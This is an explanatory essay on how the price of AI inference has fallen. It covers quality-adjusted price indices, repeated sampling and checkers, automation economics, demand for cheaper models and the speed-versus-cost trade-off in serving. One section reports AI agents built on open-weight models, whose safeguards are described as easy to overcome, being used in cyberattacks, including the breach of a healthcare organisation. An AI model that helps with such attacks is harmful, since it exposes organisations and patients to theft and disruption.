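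*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives an estimate at the slow end of the range, using the kind of index that statistical agencies use for computers. It combines 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale and estimates how the price per token changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). An index that followed each product's own price fell by only 7% a year. Such an index records no change when a much better model goes on sale at the same price as an existing one, although buyers now get more for their money.

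The average listed price of the models on sale rose slightly over that time. The entire decline in quality-adjusted price came from better models arriving at similar prices, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. The new models included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February and two small versions of GPT-5 in September. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. The trend therefore depends largely on individual releases, and it would slow if enough companies held theirs back.

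### Why the estimates differ

The table sets the estimates side by side. Its last column assumes that each rate continues unchanged, which is doubtful.

| Estimate | Price of what | Period | Yearly fall | Time for a thousandfold drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, undominated models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold (science), 11.7-fold (mathematics) | 4.1 years, 2.8 years |
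| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer, with a human expert as fallback | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2-fold (AIME), 24.5-fold (MATH-500) | 5.9 years, 2.2 years |
| Adamczewski | A token from a model that reaches a given score | From April 2023 | 9- to 900-fold | 3.1 years to 1 year |
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to a given score | Since 2023 | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 13.5 years |

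Estimates differ partly because some measure the price per token and others the price per task. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. This happened often as reasoning models spread, and Gundlach and colleagues give it as one reason why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 range. Token use can also fall. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra needed only a third as many tokens for coding work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so a coding task cost about the same.

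The measured rate also depends on the period studied. The 2025 range includes 2023, when commercial language models were new and prices may have fallen unusually fast. Prices also fall much faster in the first months after models reach a given score, so a researcher who tracks newly reached scores will find a faster fall than one who tracks scores reached two years ago.

The largest gap, between Zhu's estimate and the others, is probably due mostly to the choice of models. Epoch AI looked for the cheapest route to each score and Gundlach and colleagues kept only undominated models, whereas Zhu's index also covers expensive and outdated ones. Most buyers fall between these two approaches, since they don't switch to the best deal every week. But the choice of models can't explain the whole gap. When Zhu took only the cheapest listing among reasonably capable models, the price per token still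 fell by just 37% to 57% a year, depending on how capable the models had to be.

A per-task index might settle the matter, but Zhu could not produce a reliable one because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu reported a per-task result in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew it in the revision. A company blog post, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, tracked Artificial Analysis' cost per task at each level of capability and found it had fallen about 30-fold in the year to August 2026.

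Even the choice of method for fitting a line to the data can greatly change the estimated rate. The LessWrong post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* gives halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months for one coding benchmark, using three standard methods. Over a year, the first implies a 31-fold fall in price and the last a fall of more than 3,000-fold. Any single estimate should therefore be given a wide margin of error, especially if it shows a very fast fall.

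The lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score seems to fall about 5- to 15-fold a year, and much faster just after a model first reaches that score. The typical price on offer falls much more slowly.

### Prices in late 2026

Prices fell unusually quickly in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index and reports the average cost per task. In late September, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task. OpenAI then released GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point lower and cost $0.72, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). GPT-6 Sol had been on sale for a week at almost identical token prices and cost $1.05 per task.

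Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. If Astra's cost had not changed since September, Sol cost about 49 cents per task. OpenAI had not changed Sol's token prices. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models do better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens.

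A price that falls to 15% in eleven weeks would, at that rate, drop about 10,000-fold in a year. That is unlikely, partly because the starting price was so high. At launch, Astra had only equalled the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, although it did better on coding. A fairer comparison might start from GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.99 per task in September. About four months later, GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher at roughly a quarter of that price. If that rate continued, the price would still fall more than 13-fold in a year.

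These costs also depend on which tasks are in the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives a cost of $1.67 per task on an earlier version of the index for the same model that cost $3.26 on a later version, though its token prices hadn't changed. Comparing different models' costs across versions could therefore show a price cut or rise that never happened.

Meta's Muse Ember, released on 9 November, scored 36 on the index at 14 cents per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had the same score and token prices but cost 41 cents per task, a threefold difference that a buyer comparing only price lists would have missed. Meta's larger model, Muse Wonder, scored 44 but cost $6.95 per task, about fifty times as much as Ember. Ember advanced the frontier under the dominance test because no model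 scored as high for less, although its score was far below the highest.

Competition may be keeping prices under pressure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* observed that human voters rated the top models so similarly in blind comparisons that companies increasingly had to compete on cost and reliability.

### Whether the cheap model really does the same work

All of these estimates treat two models with the same score as equally capable, which often overstates the capability of the cheaper one. GPT-6.2 Sol equalled GPT-6 Astra on the overall index but scored three points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on a separate index of coding agents. Artificial Analysis traced the drop to a test of answering questions about software, where GPT-6.2 Sol more often left out key facts. GPT-6.1 Sol had already been two points behind GPT-6 Astra on coding, so GPT-6.2 Sol was probably about five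 points behind. For a programmer, the price of Astra's performance had therefore not fallen to 15% of its earlier level.

Muse Ember is more uneven. It equalled Muse Wonder on one test of automating office software, but it answered 21.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, against 34.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 50.5% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It mostly declined the questions it couldn't answer, and it made things up half as often as Haiku. Meta AI Research's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes it as a model for work that agents repeat all day, such as extracting information and parsing long documents. Buyers get the full benefit of its low price for that kind of work, but not for looking up facts.

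Benchmark scores may be inflated. If a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data, the model will score better on them than on new questions of the same difficulty. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that anchored the capability scale and found that six behaved differently for models from different years. Such leakage could explain this, but so could other changes between years. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the measured value of the improvements and slowed the yearly price decline to about 30%. With a less conservative statistical method, leaving them out cut the decline from 59% to 32%. An estimate of how much cheaper a given capability has become can therefore be badly wrong even when people agree on which model is better.

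Searching for the cheapest model at each score also introduces a bias, because it favors models that did well on that particular benchmark through luck or because their developers trained for it. This may partly explain why Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell more slowly among all models than among undominated ones, although their own explanation is that developers of the other models had different goals, such as quick replies.

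Even so, the price drops are real. A 725-fold drop would still be large if the figure were considerably inflated, and GPT-6.2 Sol also came within a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a robotics test. But a model can score high on a benchmark and still fall short on real work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organization gave six models real tasks from its staff's work in November 2026, and none met its standard for employees, including the top two models on its capabilities index.

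When people have to check a model's output, a lower model price may barely reduce the total cost. Suppose it costs $1 to have a model draft a report and $10 in a reviewer's time to check it. If the model's price falls a hundredfold, the cost of a checked report falls from $11 to $10.01, or 9%. Other tasks need no reviewer. For example, an attacker can use a program to test whether a flaw that a model found in hospital software is real, so the attacker's total cost is close to the price of the model.

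## What a lower price lets people do

An attacker with a program that confirms real flaws can use a model that is usually wrong, by running it many times and discarding the failures. At a lower price, the same budget buys more attempts, which can raise the chance of finishing a task without any change in the model. A lower price can also make a model cheaper than a worker, or bring in users who could not afford it before.

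### More attempts for the same money

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p* (a probability here, not a price). One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of attempts and a user has $10 to spend. At $1 per attempt, the user can make ten attempts and has a 40% chance of at least one success. At 10 cents, the user can make a hundred and has a 99% chance. If the user can recognise a success and stops there, the average bill also falls, from about $8 to about $2, because the first success usually comes long before the hundredth attempt.

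The same price cut raises the chance of success much less for other values of *p*. A model that succeeds half the time will almost certainly succeed within ten attempts, so cheaper attempts save money but hardly change the outcome. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the cut raises the user's chance of success from 1% to 9.5%, which is still poor. The gain is largest for tasks that a model can do occasionally but not reliably.

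In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran models up to 10,000 times per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems in which automatic tests check each fix. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43%.

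Several attempts with a weak, cheap model could also solve more problems for less money than one attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model cost 3.6 cents per problem and solved 29.6% of them. With the same surrounding software, one attempt with GPT-4o cost 13 cents and solved 24.0%, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 17 cents and solved 26.7%. These models are long out of date.

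### Tasks that stay out of reach

These gains are large, but much smaller than the formula predicts. At 15.9% per attempt, five independent attempts should solve 58% of the problems, about twice the actual figure. Another model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000 attempts, compared with the 86% that the formula predicts.

The shortfall arises because a benchmark's success rate averages over easy and hard problems. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at half the tasks and never succeeds at the other half. Its average is 5%, as in the $10 example, but ten attempts per task now solve 33% of the tasks and a hundred solve 50%, the most that any number of attempts can solve. If a user doesn't know which kind of task they have, each failure makes it more likely that the model can't solve it. After ten failures, that probability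 has risen from 50% to 74%.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that whenever problems differ in difficulty, the formula applied to the average success rate gives an upper limit on coverage. As attempts increase, coverage approaches the share of problems that the model can ever solve, but it may approach slowly because the hardest solvable problems need many attempts. Bay and Yearick also found that repeated attempts at the same problem were close to independent, so the formula's error comes mainly from some problems being much harder for the model than others.

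Some tasks do seem to be out of reach. Brown and colleagues tried eight models from the Pythia family on the programming contest problems, and none solved any of them in 10,000 attempts. A lower price doesn't help with such tasks, which need a more capable model. But a low score on one attempt doesn't prove that a task is out of reach. One of those Pythia models, with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000.

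### When nobody can recognise the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer appears anywhere among the attempts. That is enough if a program, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics, can identify the correct answer. Without such a program, the user has to find it among conflicting answers.

Brown and colleagues measured how much this matters using the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then selected one answer per problem, either by taking the most common answer or by using a second model trained to score answers. The share of problems for which the best of these methods selected a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

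Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts, one wrong answer in 40%, and various other answers in the rest. A vote over thousands of attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer, so the user pays more for a worse result than a single attempt would give. Bay and Yearick argue that voting gains little after a few dozen attempts. This helps explain why Erol and colleagues found that voting over three or four attempts did not lower the cost of a correct answer.

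An unreliable checker also limits what a lower price lets people do. Suppose the model succeeds on 5% of attempts, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten. In 1,000 attempts, it accepts 50 correct answers and about 95 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about a third of the time. A lower price lets the user make more attempts but doesn't change that share. This user would gain more from a better checker than from a cheaper model, because if the checker accepted only one wrong answer in a hundred, 84% of accepted answers would be right.

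The method in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses a small trial to measure the checker's errors and determine how much to rely on it. It also accounts for errors that several models share and mistakes that the checker repeats when run again, since both make a second opinion less useful.

A user can instead spend the money on one longer attempt, in which the model reasons for more tokens before answering. This avoids the selection problem because there is only one answer. The returns diminish here too. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of inference compute until they approach the maximum, so each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points. OpenAI's two o3 configurations differ 172-fold in compute, which is a little over two such steps. If the price of a given score falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the larger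 configuration's score would cost about as much after two years as the smaller one's did at the start.

### When a model costs less than a worker

A price cut can also matter when one attempt is enough, because the buyer may be comparing the model with a person. Suppose an insurer's clerk costs $30 an hour, including overheads, and takes 20 minutes to process a claim, so each claim costs $10. A model can do the work, but the clerk must spend four minutes checking each result, which costs $2, and redo one claim in ten from the beginning, which adds an average of $1. The insurer saves money only if the model costs less than $7 per claim.

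| Model's price per claim | Total, with checks and corrections | Saving compared with the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $123 | None |
| $12 | $15 | None |
| $1.20 | $4.20 | $5.80 |
| 12 cents | $3.12 | $6.88 |

The price falls tenfold with each row. The first cut changes nothing at the insurer. The second could move most of the work from the clerk to the model, and the third adds only about a dollar to the saving. A steady fall in price can therefore abruptly change who does the work, long after the model became capable of it.

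The price at which the model becomes cheaper than a clerk depends on wages. In a country where a clerk costs $3 an hour, the same claim costs $1 to process by hand. Checks and corrections cost 30 cents, so the model must cost less than 70 cents per claim to be cheaper. A model priced at $1.20 per claim would replace the first clerk but not this one.

The table also leaves out the cost of getting started. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, an account of a workshop for economists, reports that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions about automation. Suppose the insurer must spend $200,000 to connect the model to its records and retrain staff. With 100,000 claims a year and a saving of $5.80 on each, the insurer recovers the money in about four months. A small insurer with 5,000 claims a year needs almost seven years. A further tenfold price cut would shorten that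 to just under six, so the small insurer would gain far more from a product easier to install.

Wages are the wrong comparison for work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Work on the archive with ten million old contracts is probably an example.

### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues worked out their access and performance effects for the cost of training a model. They express performance as *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ(*i*) is the number of operations the hardware provides for an investment of *i* dollars, and *f*ₐ is the performance the algorithms get from those operations. Better hardware or algorithms raise performance at every level of investment, so a given performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

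The biggest spenders can stay ahead even when efficiency improves for everyone. Suppose every tenfold increase in spending or efficiency adds ten points to a model's score. A company that spends $1 billion is then 30 points ahead of a university laboratory that spends $1 million. If efficiency improves a thousandfold, the laboratory reaches the company's old score, but the company also gains 30 points. Pilz and colleagues add that the leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.

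The gap closes if performance reaches a ceiling, or if further improvement stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing from a better program. The same could happen with harmful tasks. Once a cheap model can break into a badly protected network, a stronger model adds little against that target.

The same two effects apply to people who use models rather than train them. The user whose chance of success rose from 40% to 99% on a $10 budget benefited from the performance effect. The access effect let someone with only 10 cents afford a first attempt. Pilz and colleagues point out that APIs and open-weight models give people abilities they could never have afforded to develop themselves. An API provider can still block misuse, but a developer can't take back a model's parameters after publishing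 them.

### How much more people use a cheaper model

How far access spreads depends on how usage responds to price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in usage for each 1% change in price. If the elasticity is −1, halving the price doubles usage and total spending stays the same. If usage responds more strongly, total spending rises as the price falls. This is the condition for the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it.

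Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) examined daily usage there from January to April 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google released that February, was strong for its price but did not have the best benchmark scores. Its usage quickly exceeded that of every comparable model in the study, and none of those models obviously lost users. Fradkin interpreted this to mean that Gemini 2.0 Flash had greatly expanded the market. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew usage mainly from its predecessor.

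This is suggestive, but Fradkin could not rule out another cause, such as a large app joining OpenRouter at the same time. Fradkin also said that how demand responds to price is an open question, because answering it would require following the same model through price changes.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, attempted this with open-weight models, which several companies sell at different prices. They compared providers of the same model on the same day, allowing for lasting differences between providers. Comparing different models would mislead, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more users. They estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, so a provider that halved its price would sell about 2.2 times as many tokens.

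But many of those extra tokens would come from rival providers, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers, so the response of the whole market must be smaller. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They say the response could be stronger over several years, because firms take time to decide how to use AI. They also found that new releases rarely caused an unusual jump in total usage on OpenRouter, which weakens the case that Gemini 2.0 Flash greatly expanded the market.

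Even if demand responds weakly to price, usage can grow a lot when prices fall as fast as they have. With an elasticity of −0.5, a tenfold price cut would roughly triple usage. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that overall demand was not very sensitive to price. But some very cheap, fast models spread to many more tasks, and their total usage rose sharply.

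As prices fell, many buyers seem to have chosen better models over smaller bills. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid for input on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million tokens throughout 2025. Over the same period, the median capability of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model available scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models at about 0.6 or below.

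Buyers often choose more expensive models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models processed 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter even though they cost six times as much as open-weight models on average. They estimate that their data cover just under 1% of the inference market. All these studies rely heavily on OpenRouter, which leaves out consumer apps such as ChatGPT, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

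### Familiar cyberattacks at lower cost

Attackers benefit from lower prices too. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attackers use software that lets a model act as an agent, searching everything a target has exposed to the internet and trying to exploit any weakness it finds. Security teams originally built such software to test their own defences. Attackers combine it with cheap, capable open-weight models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

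The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools the agents used offered "no new capability", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Yet it described the software as contributing to "an uplift in capability", because the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale. Both statements can be true because the hardest attack that anyone can carry out has not changed, but an ordinary attacker can now get much more done.

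One case shows how little skill this can take. Johnson recounts a conference talk in which an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. The analyst said many groups use older open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

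Low prices explain only part of the rise in attacks. The software around the models also improved, and attackers chose models whose developers could not cut them off. The NCSC's account doesn't separate these causes. The size of the rise is also uncertain. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November British officials were still saying that experts had not seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws being found. The attacks are also easy to detect, so victims may report a larger share of them than of older attacks that were harder to detect.

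The NCSC believes that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Organisations could have fixed most of the weaknesses earlier and still can, so these attacks are less alarming than ones with no known defence. But many organisations had left those weaknesses alone because few attackers would bother to look for them. A criminal who expects to make $200 from a small clinic won't spend a week breaking in, but might spend $5 on an agent. The clinic may have been safe mainly because it wasn't worth attacking, and cheap agents remove that protection.

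### Whether wide access can be as dangerous as a new peak

For harms that add up, such as theft and fraud, the number of attackers can matter as much as how capable the best one is. A thousand attacks that each cost a victim $100,000 do as much financial damage as one that costs $100 million.

Wide access can matter even more when a single misuse would be a disaster. The formula for repeated attempts applies here, with *k* as the number of users and *p* as each user's chance of causing the disaster in a given year. If *p* is one in a million, a thousand users create a yearly risk of 0.1%, and a million users create a risk of 63%. This assumes that users act independently and that safeguards don't improve as access widens. A developer can also choose its first thousand users carefully, which is much harder with a million.

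A new peak in capability is worse in one respect, because defenders may have no remedy ready. Fixing known flaws is not enough against a model that can find unknown ones. A week after its report on familiar attacks, the NCSC published a second warning. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet.

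Defenders can use the strongest models too, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could find and repair weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. This has begun to happen with software. According to Martin, the head of the NCSC said that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. But a repair protects only the organisations that install it, and a cheap AI agent can keep looking for those that haven't. Defence may be harder still in biology, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design.

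## How models are made to answer faster, and what it costs

The AI agents behind the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 were cheaper and faster than human attackers, but a company that runs a model usually has to trade speed against cost. Serving more users at once on the same chips lowers the price per token but slows the responses each user gets.

### Speed for one user and speed for everyone

Serial speed is how many tokens per second a model produces in a single sequence, where each token depends on the last. Throughput is how many tokens per second a machine produces for all its users combined. A machine that serves 100 users at 50 tokens per second each has a throughput of 5,000 tokens per second. If the operator adds another 100 users and everyone's speed drops to 40, throughput rises to 8,000 and each token costs less, but every user waits longer.

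Users notice latency, the delay between a request and a usable answer. It includes network delays and the time the model takes to read the request and write any reasoning before answering. Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at up to 54 tokens per second, with the first token arriving after 2.46 seconds at the lowest effort setting. At those speeds, a 500-token answer takes about 12 seconds. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits more than a minute and a half.

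### The limit set by memory

A chip keeps a model's parameters, or weights, in memory beside the processor. To compute one token, the processor has to read every weight that the token uses. For the next token it has to read the weights again, because its own internal memory is far too small to hold them. The time per token is therefore at least

size of the weights used ÷ memory bandwidth

where the bandwidth is how much data the processor can read per second.

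Llama 3 70B is an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, its weights fill 70 gigabytes on a single Nvidia H100 chip, which can read at most 3,300 gigabytes per second (Erdil, 2025, *Inference Economics of Language Models*). The chip has to read all the weights to generate each token, which takes 21 milliseconds and limits one user to 47 tokens per second. Each token also needs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. The chip can perform 2 million billion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds and the processor spends over 99% of its time waiting for data.

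### Sharing each reading among users

Operators fill that idle time by serving users in batches. The processor reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token for everyone in the batch. In this example, about 300 users can share each reading before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading does. Up to that point, adding users doesn't slow anyone down. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $12 with one user and about 4 cents with 300.

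The same method works on a user's prompt, because the model already has all of the prompt's tokens and can process them together. This is why providers charge less for input than for output.

Smaller batches can make a model faster because the chips must read not only the weights but also a stored record of each user's text so far (the KV cache), which users can't share. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, whose weights take up 244 gigabytes. For a user with 100,000 tokens of text, the record takes up another 36 gigabytes. With 20 such users, the chips read 964 gigabytes to produce one token for each user, and with one user they read 280. If reading is the only bottleneck, going from 20 users to one therefore makes the model about 3.4 times as fast and each token about 5.8 times as expensive.

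### Splitting the model over more chips

An operator can also divide the weights among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. The chips then have to exchange results several times in each of the model's layers, and the exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows. Erdil first describes this with a simplified formula:

time per token = 2 · *L* · *m* · *h* · (√*N* − 1) + *W*/(*N* · *B*)

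Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the number of layers, *m* the number of exchanges per layer, *h* the time for a message to pass from one chip to the next, *W* the size of the weights and *B* the memory bandwidth of one chip. The square root appears because each exchange involves only about √*N* of the chips. For Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and a millionth of a second per message, the formula gives these times in milliseconds:

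| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Total | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 0 | 21.2 | 47 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 5.9 | 168 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 308 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 208 |

In Erdil's simpler estimate, adding chips beyond about 16 makes the model slower, however much the operator is willing to spend. A fuller estimate, which includes the fixed delay in starting each exchange and each calculation and uses more realistic bandwidth, lowers the model's top speed to 152 tokens per second, on 24 chips.

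### Drafting with a small model

Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token each time it reads its weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, say five. The large model then checks all five at once, which takes about as long as producing one token because it reads its weights only once.

The check compares the probabilities that the two models give each drafted token. If the large model gives the token at least as high a probability as the small one did, the software accepts it. If the small model gave it 60% and the large one 30%, the software accepts it half the time. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one did. Any given text is exactly as likely to result as if the large model had written it alone, so quality doesn't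 drop.

If the large model accepts each token with probability *a*, a draft of *g* tokens yields on average

(1 − *a*^*g*)/(1 − *a*)

tokens per check. Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80%, a five-token draft yields 3.4 tokens. Suppose the large model takes 20 milliseconds per pass and the small one takes 2. The draft and the check take 30 milliseconds together, or about 9 per token, so the text appears more than twice as fast. For the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil calculates that speculative decoding raises a sensible serving speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost per million tokens rises only from $6.54 to $7.33.

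### Fewer weights to read

A model runs faster when it is smaller or when each weight is stored with fewer digits, because the chip has less data to read. For models that use all their weights for every token, Erdil finds that speed falls roughly with the square root of size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast.

Developers can also build a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel parts, called experts. Suppose a model sends each token to one expert in 32. For a single user, the chips read about 3% of the experts' weights per token. But different users' tokens need different experts. If the choices are random, the chips must read about 64% of those weights for a batch of 32 users and 96% for a batch of 100. A large batch still needs less arithmetic, but it loses most of the saving in reading weights.

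### Chips that hold the weights themselves

Some companies build chips with enough internal memory to avoid slow reads from outside memory. Groq's chips read up to 80,000 gigabytes per second, about 24 times as fast as an H100, but each holds about 0.23 gigabytes, so an operator needs around 300 of them just to hold the 70-gigabyte model. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. The chip covers about 70 square inches, compared with just over one for an H100, and holds 44 gigabytes, according to Goedecke in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*.

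Faster memory helps less than you would expect from these figures, because the chips still have to exchange results. Erdil notes that Groq was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia chips, and estimates that doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the time per token by 20% or less when users' texts are short.

### Erdil's trade-off curve

An operator who combines these methods has to choose how many chips to use, how to divide the AI model among them and how many users to put in a batch. Erdil's full model searches over those choices, accounting for how fast the chips calculate, how fast they read memory, how much data they can send one another and the delay on each message. It finds the highest serial speed for every cost per token, which gives a curve of setups that can't be made faster without raising the cost per token.

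In the simplified version, the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. In the full version, cost rises far more steeply with speed, because the data that chips send one another grows with the number of users. Fast service therefore needs small batches, so fewer users share each reading of the weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, with speculative decoding and one byte per weight, one efficient setup uses eight H100s to serve 58 users at 61 tokens per second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. Reaching the maximum speed of 122 tokens per second takes 48 chips serving one user, which costs more than $200 per million tokens at $2 per chip per hour. An operator that accepted a slightly lower speed could presumably serve many more users and avoid most of that cost.

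The model fits the 2024 market reasonably well, though Erdil had not adjusted it to match. The best commercial offer for Llama 3 70B exceeded the model's limit for serving without speculative decoding, which suggests the provider was using that technique or something like it. Speed at a given cost rose by only about 25% per generation across three generations of Nvidia chips, from the V100 to the H100.

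### Two fast coding products in February 2026

On 7 February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, then its leading model. It ran 2.5 times as fast and cost six times as much, at $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens instead of $5 and $25, as Willison (2026) reported in *Claude*. A launch discount halved the premium for the first days. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes it as the same model in a configuration that puts speed ahead of cost. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Anthropic recommended it for live debugging and quick revisions, and advised against it for long unattended jobs.

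Anthropic hasn't explained how it works. Goedecke guessed that it uses smaller batches. A reader suggested more aggressive speculative decoding instead, which Goedecke later called certainly possible. Either would raise both speed and cost. Smaller batches are at least plausible for coding agents, which work with long texts. In the Mistral example, they made the model 3.4 times as fast at 5.8 times the cost, which is not far from Anthropic's terms.

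Five days later, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark to Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, running on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens per second. Goedecke put the full model's speed at about 65 tokens per second. But Spark was less capable. Goedecke found that it got confused and misused tools in ways the full model never would, and thought the extra speed didn't make up for this because programmers spend more time dealing with an agent's mistakes than waiting for it.

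Tasks also sped up less than token generation did. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Now Running at 1K Tokens Per Second* reports that in OpenAI's demonstration, Spark built a simple game in 9 seconds, while the full model took almost 43. Spark finished less than five times as fast, even though it generated tokens about fifteen times as fast. If both models wrote the same number of tokens, roughly seven seconds of each run went to other things, such as running tools and sending data over the network, which faster token generation would not shorten.

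### Which of them moved a frontier

Neither product raised the absolute capability frontier. Fast mode ran an existing model, and Spark was weaker than a model already on sale. OpenAI judged that Spark had no plausible chance of reaching the company's threshold for high capability in cybersecurity or biology.

Fast mode let buyers use Opus 4.6 at shorter deadlines. In standard mode, the model took about 15 seconds to write 1,000 tokens, which cost 2.5 cents. In fast mode, it took about 6 seconds and cost 15 cents. A programmer who needed those tokens within ten seconds and had 15 cents to spend could now use Opus 4.6. Unless an equally good model already ran that fast, this raised the best score available at that budget and deadline. Fast mode didn't help programmers who could spend only 10 cents or who could wait a minute.

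But if smaller batches explain the speed, Anthropic chose a different point on an existing trade-off curve and began selling it, without improving the technology. Anthropic said in the announcement Willison quotes that its own teams had been building with the faster version. So the frontier had moved earlier for Anthropic's staff, and the launch gave customers the same access.

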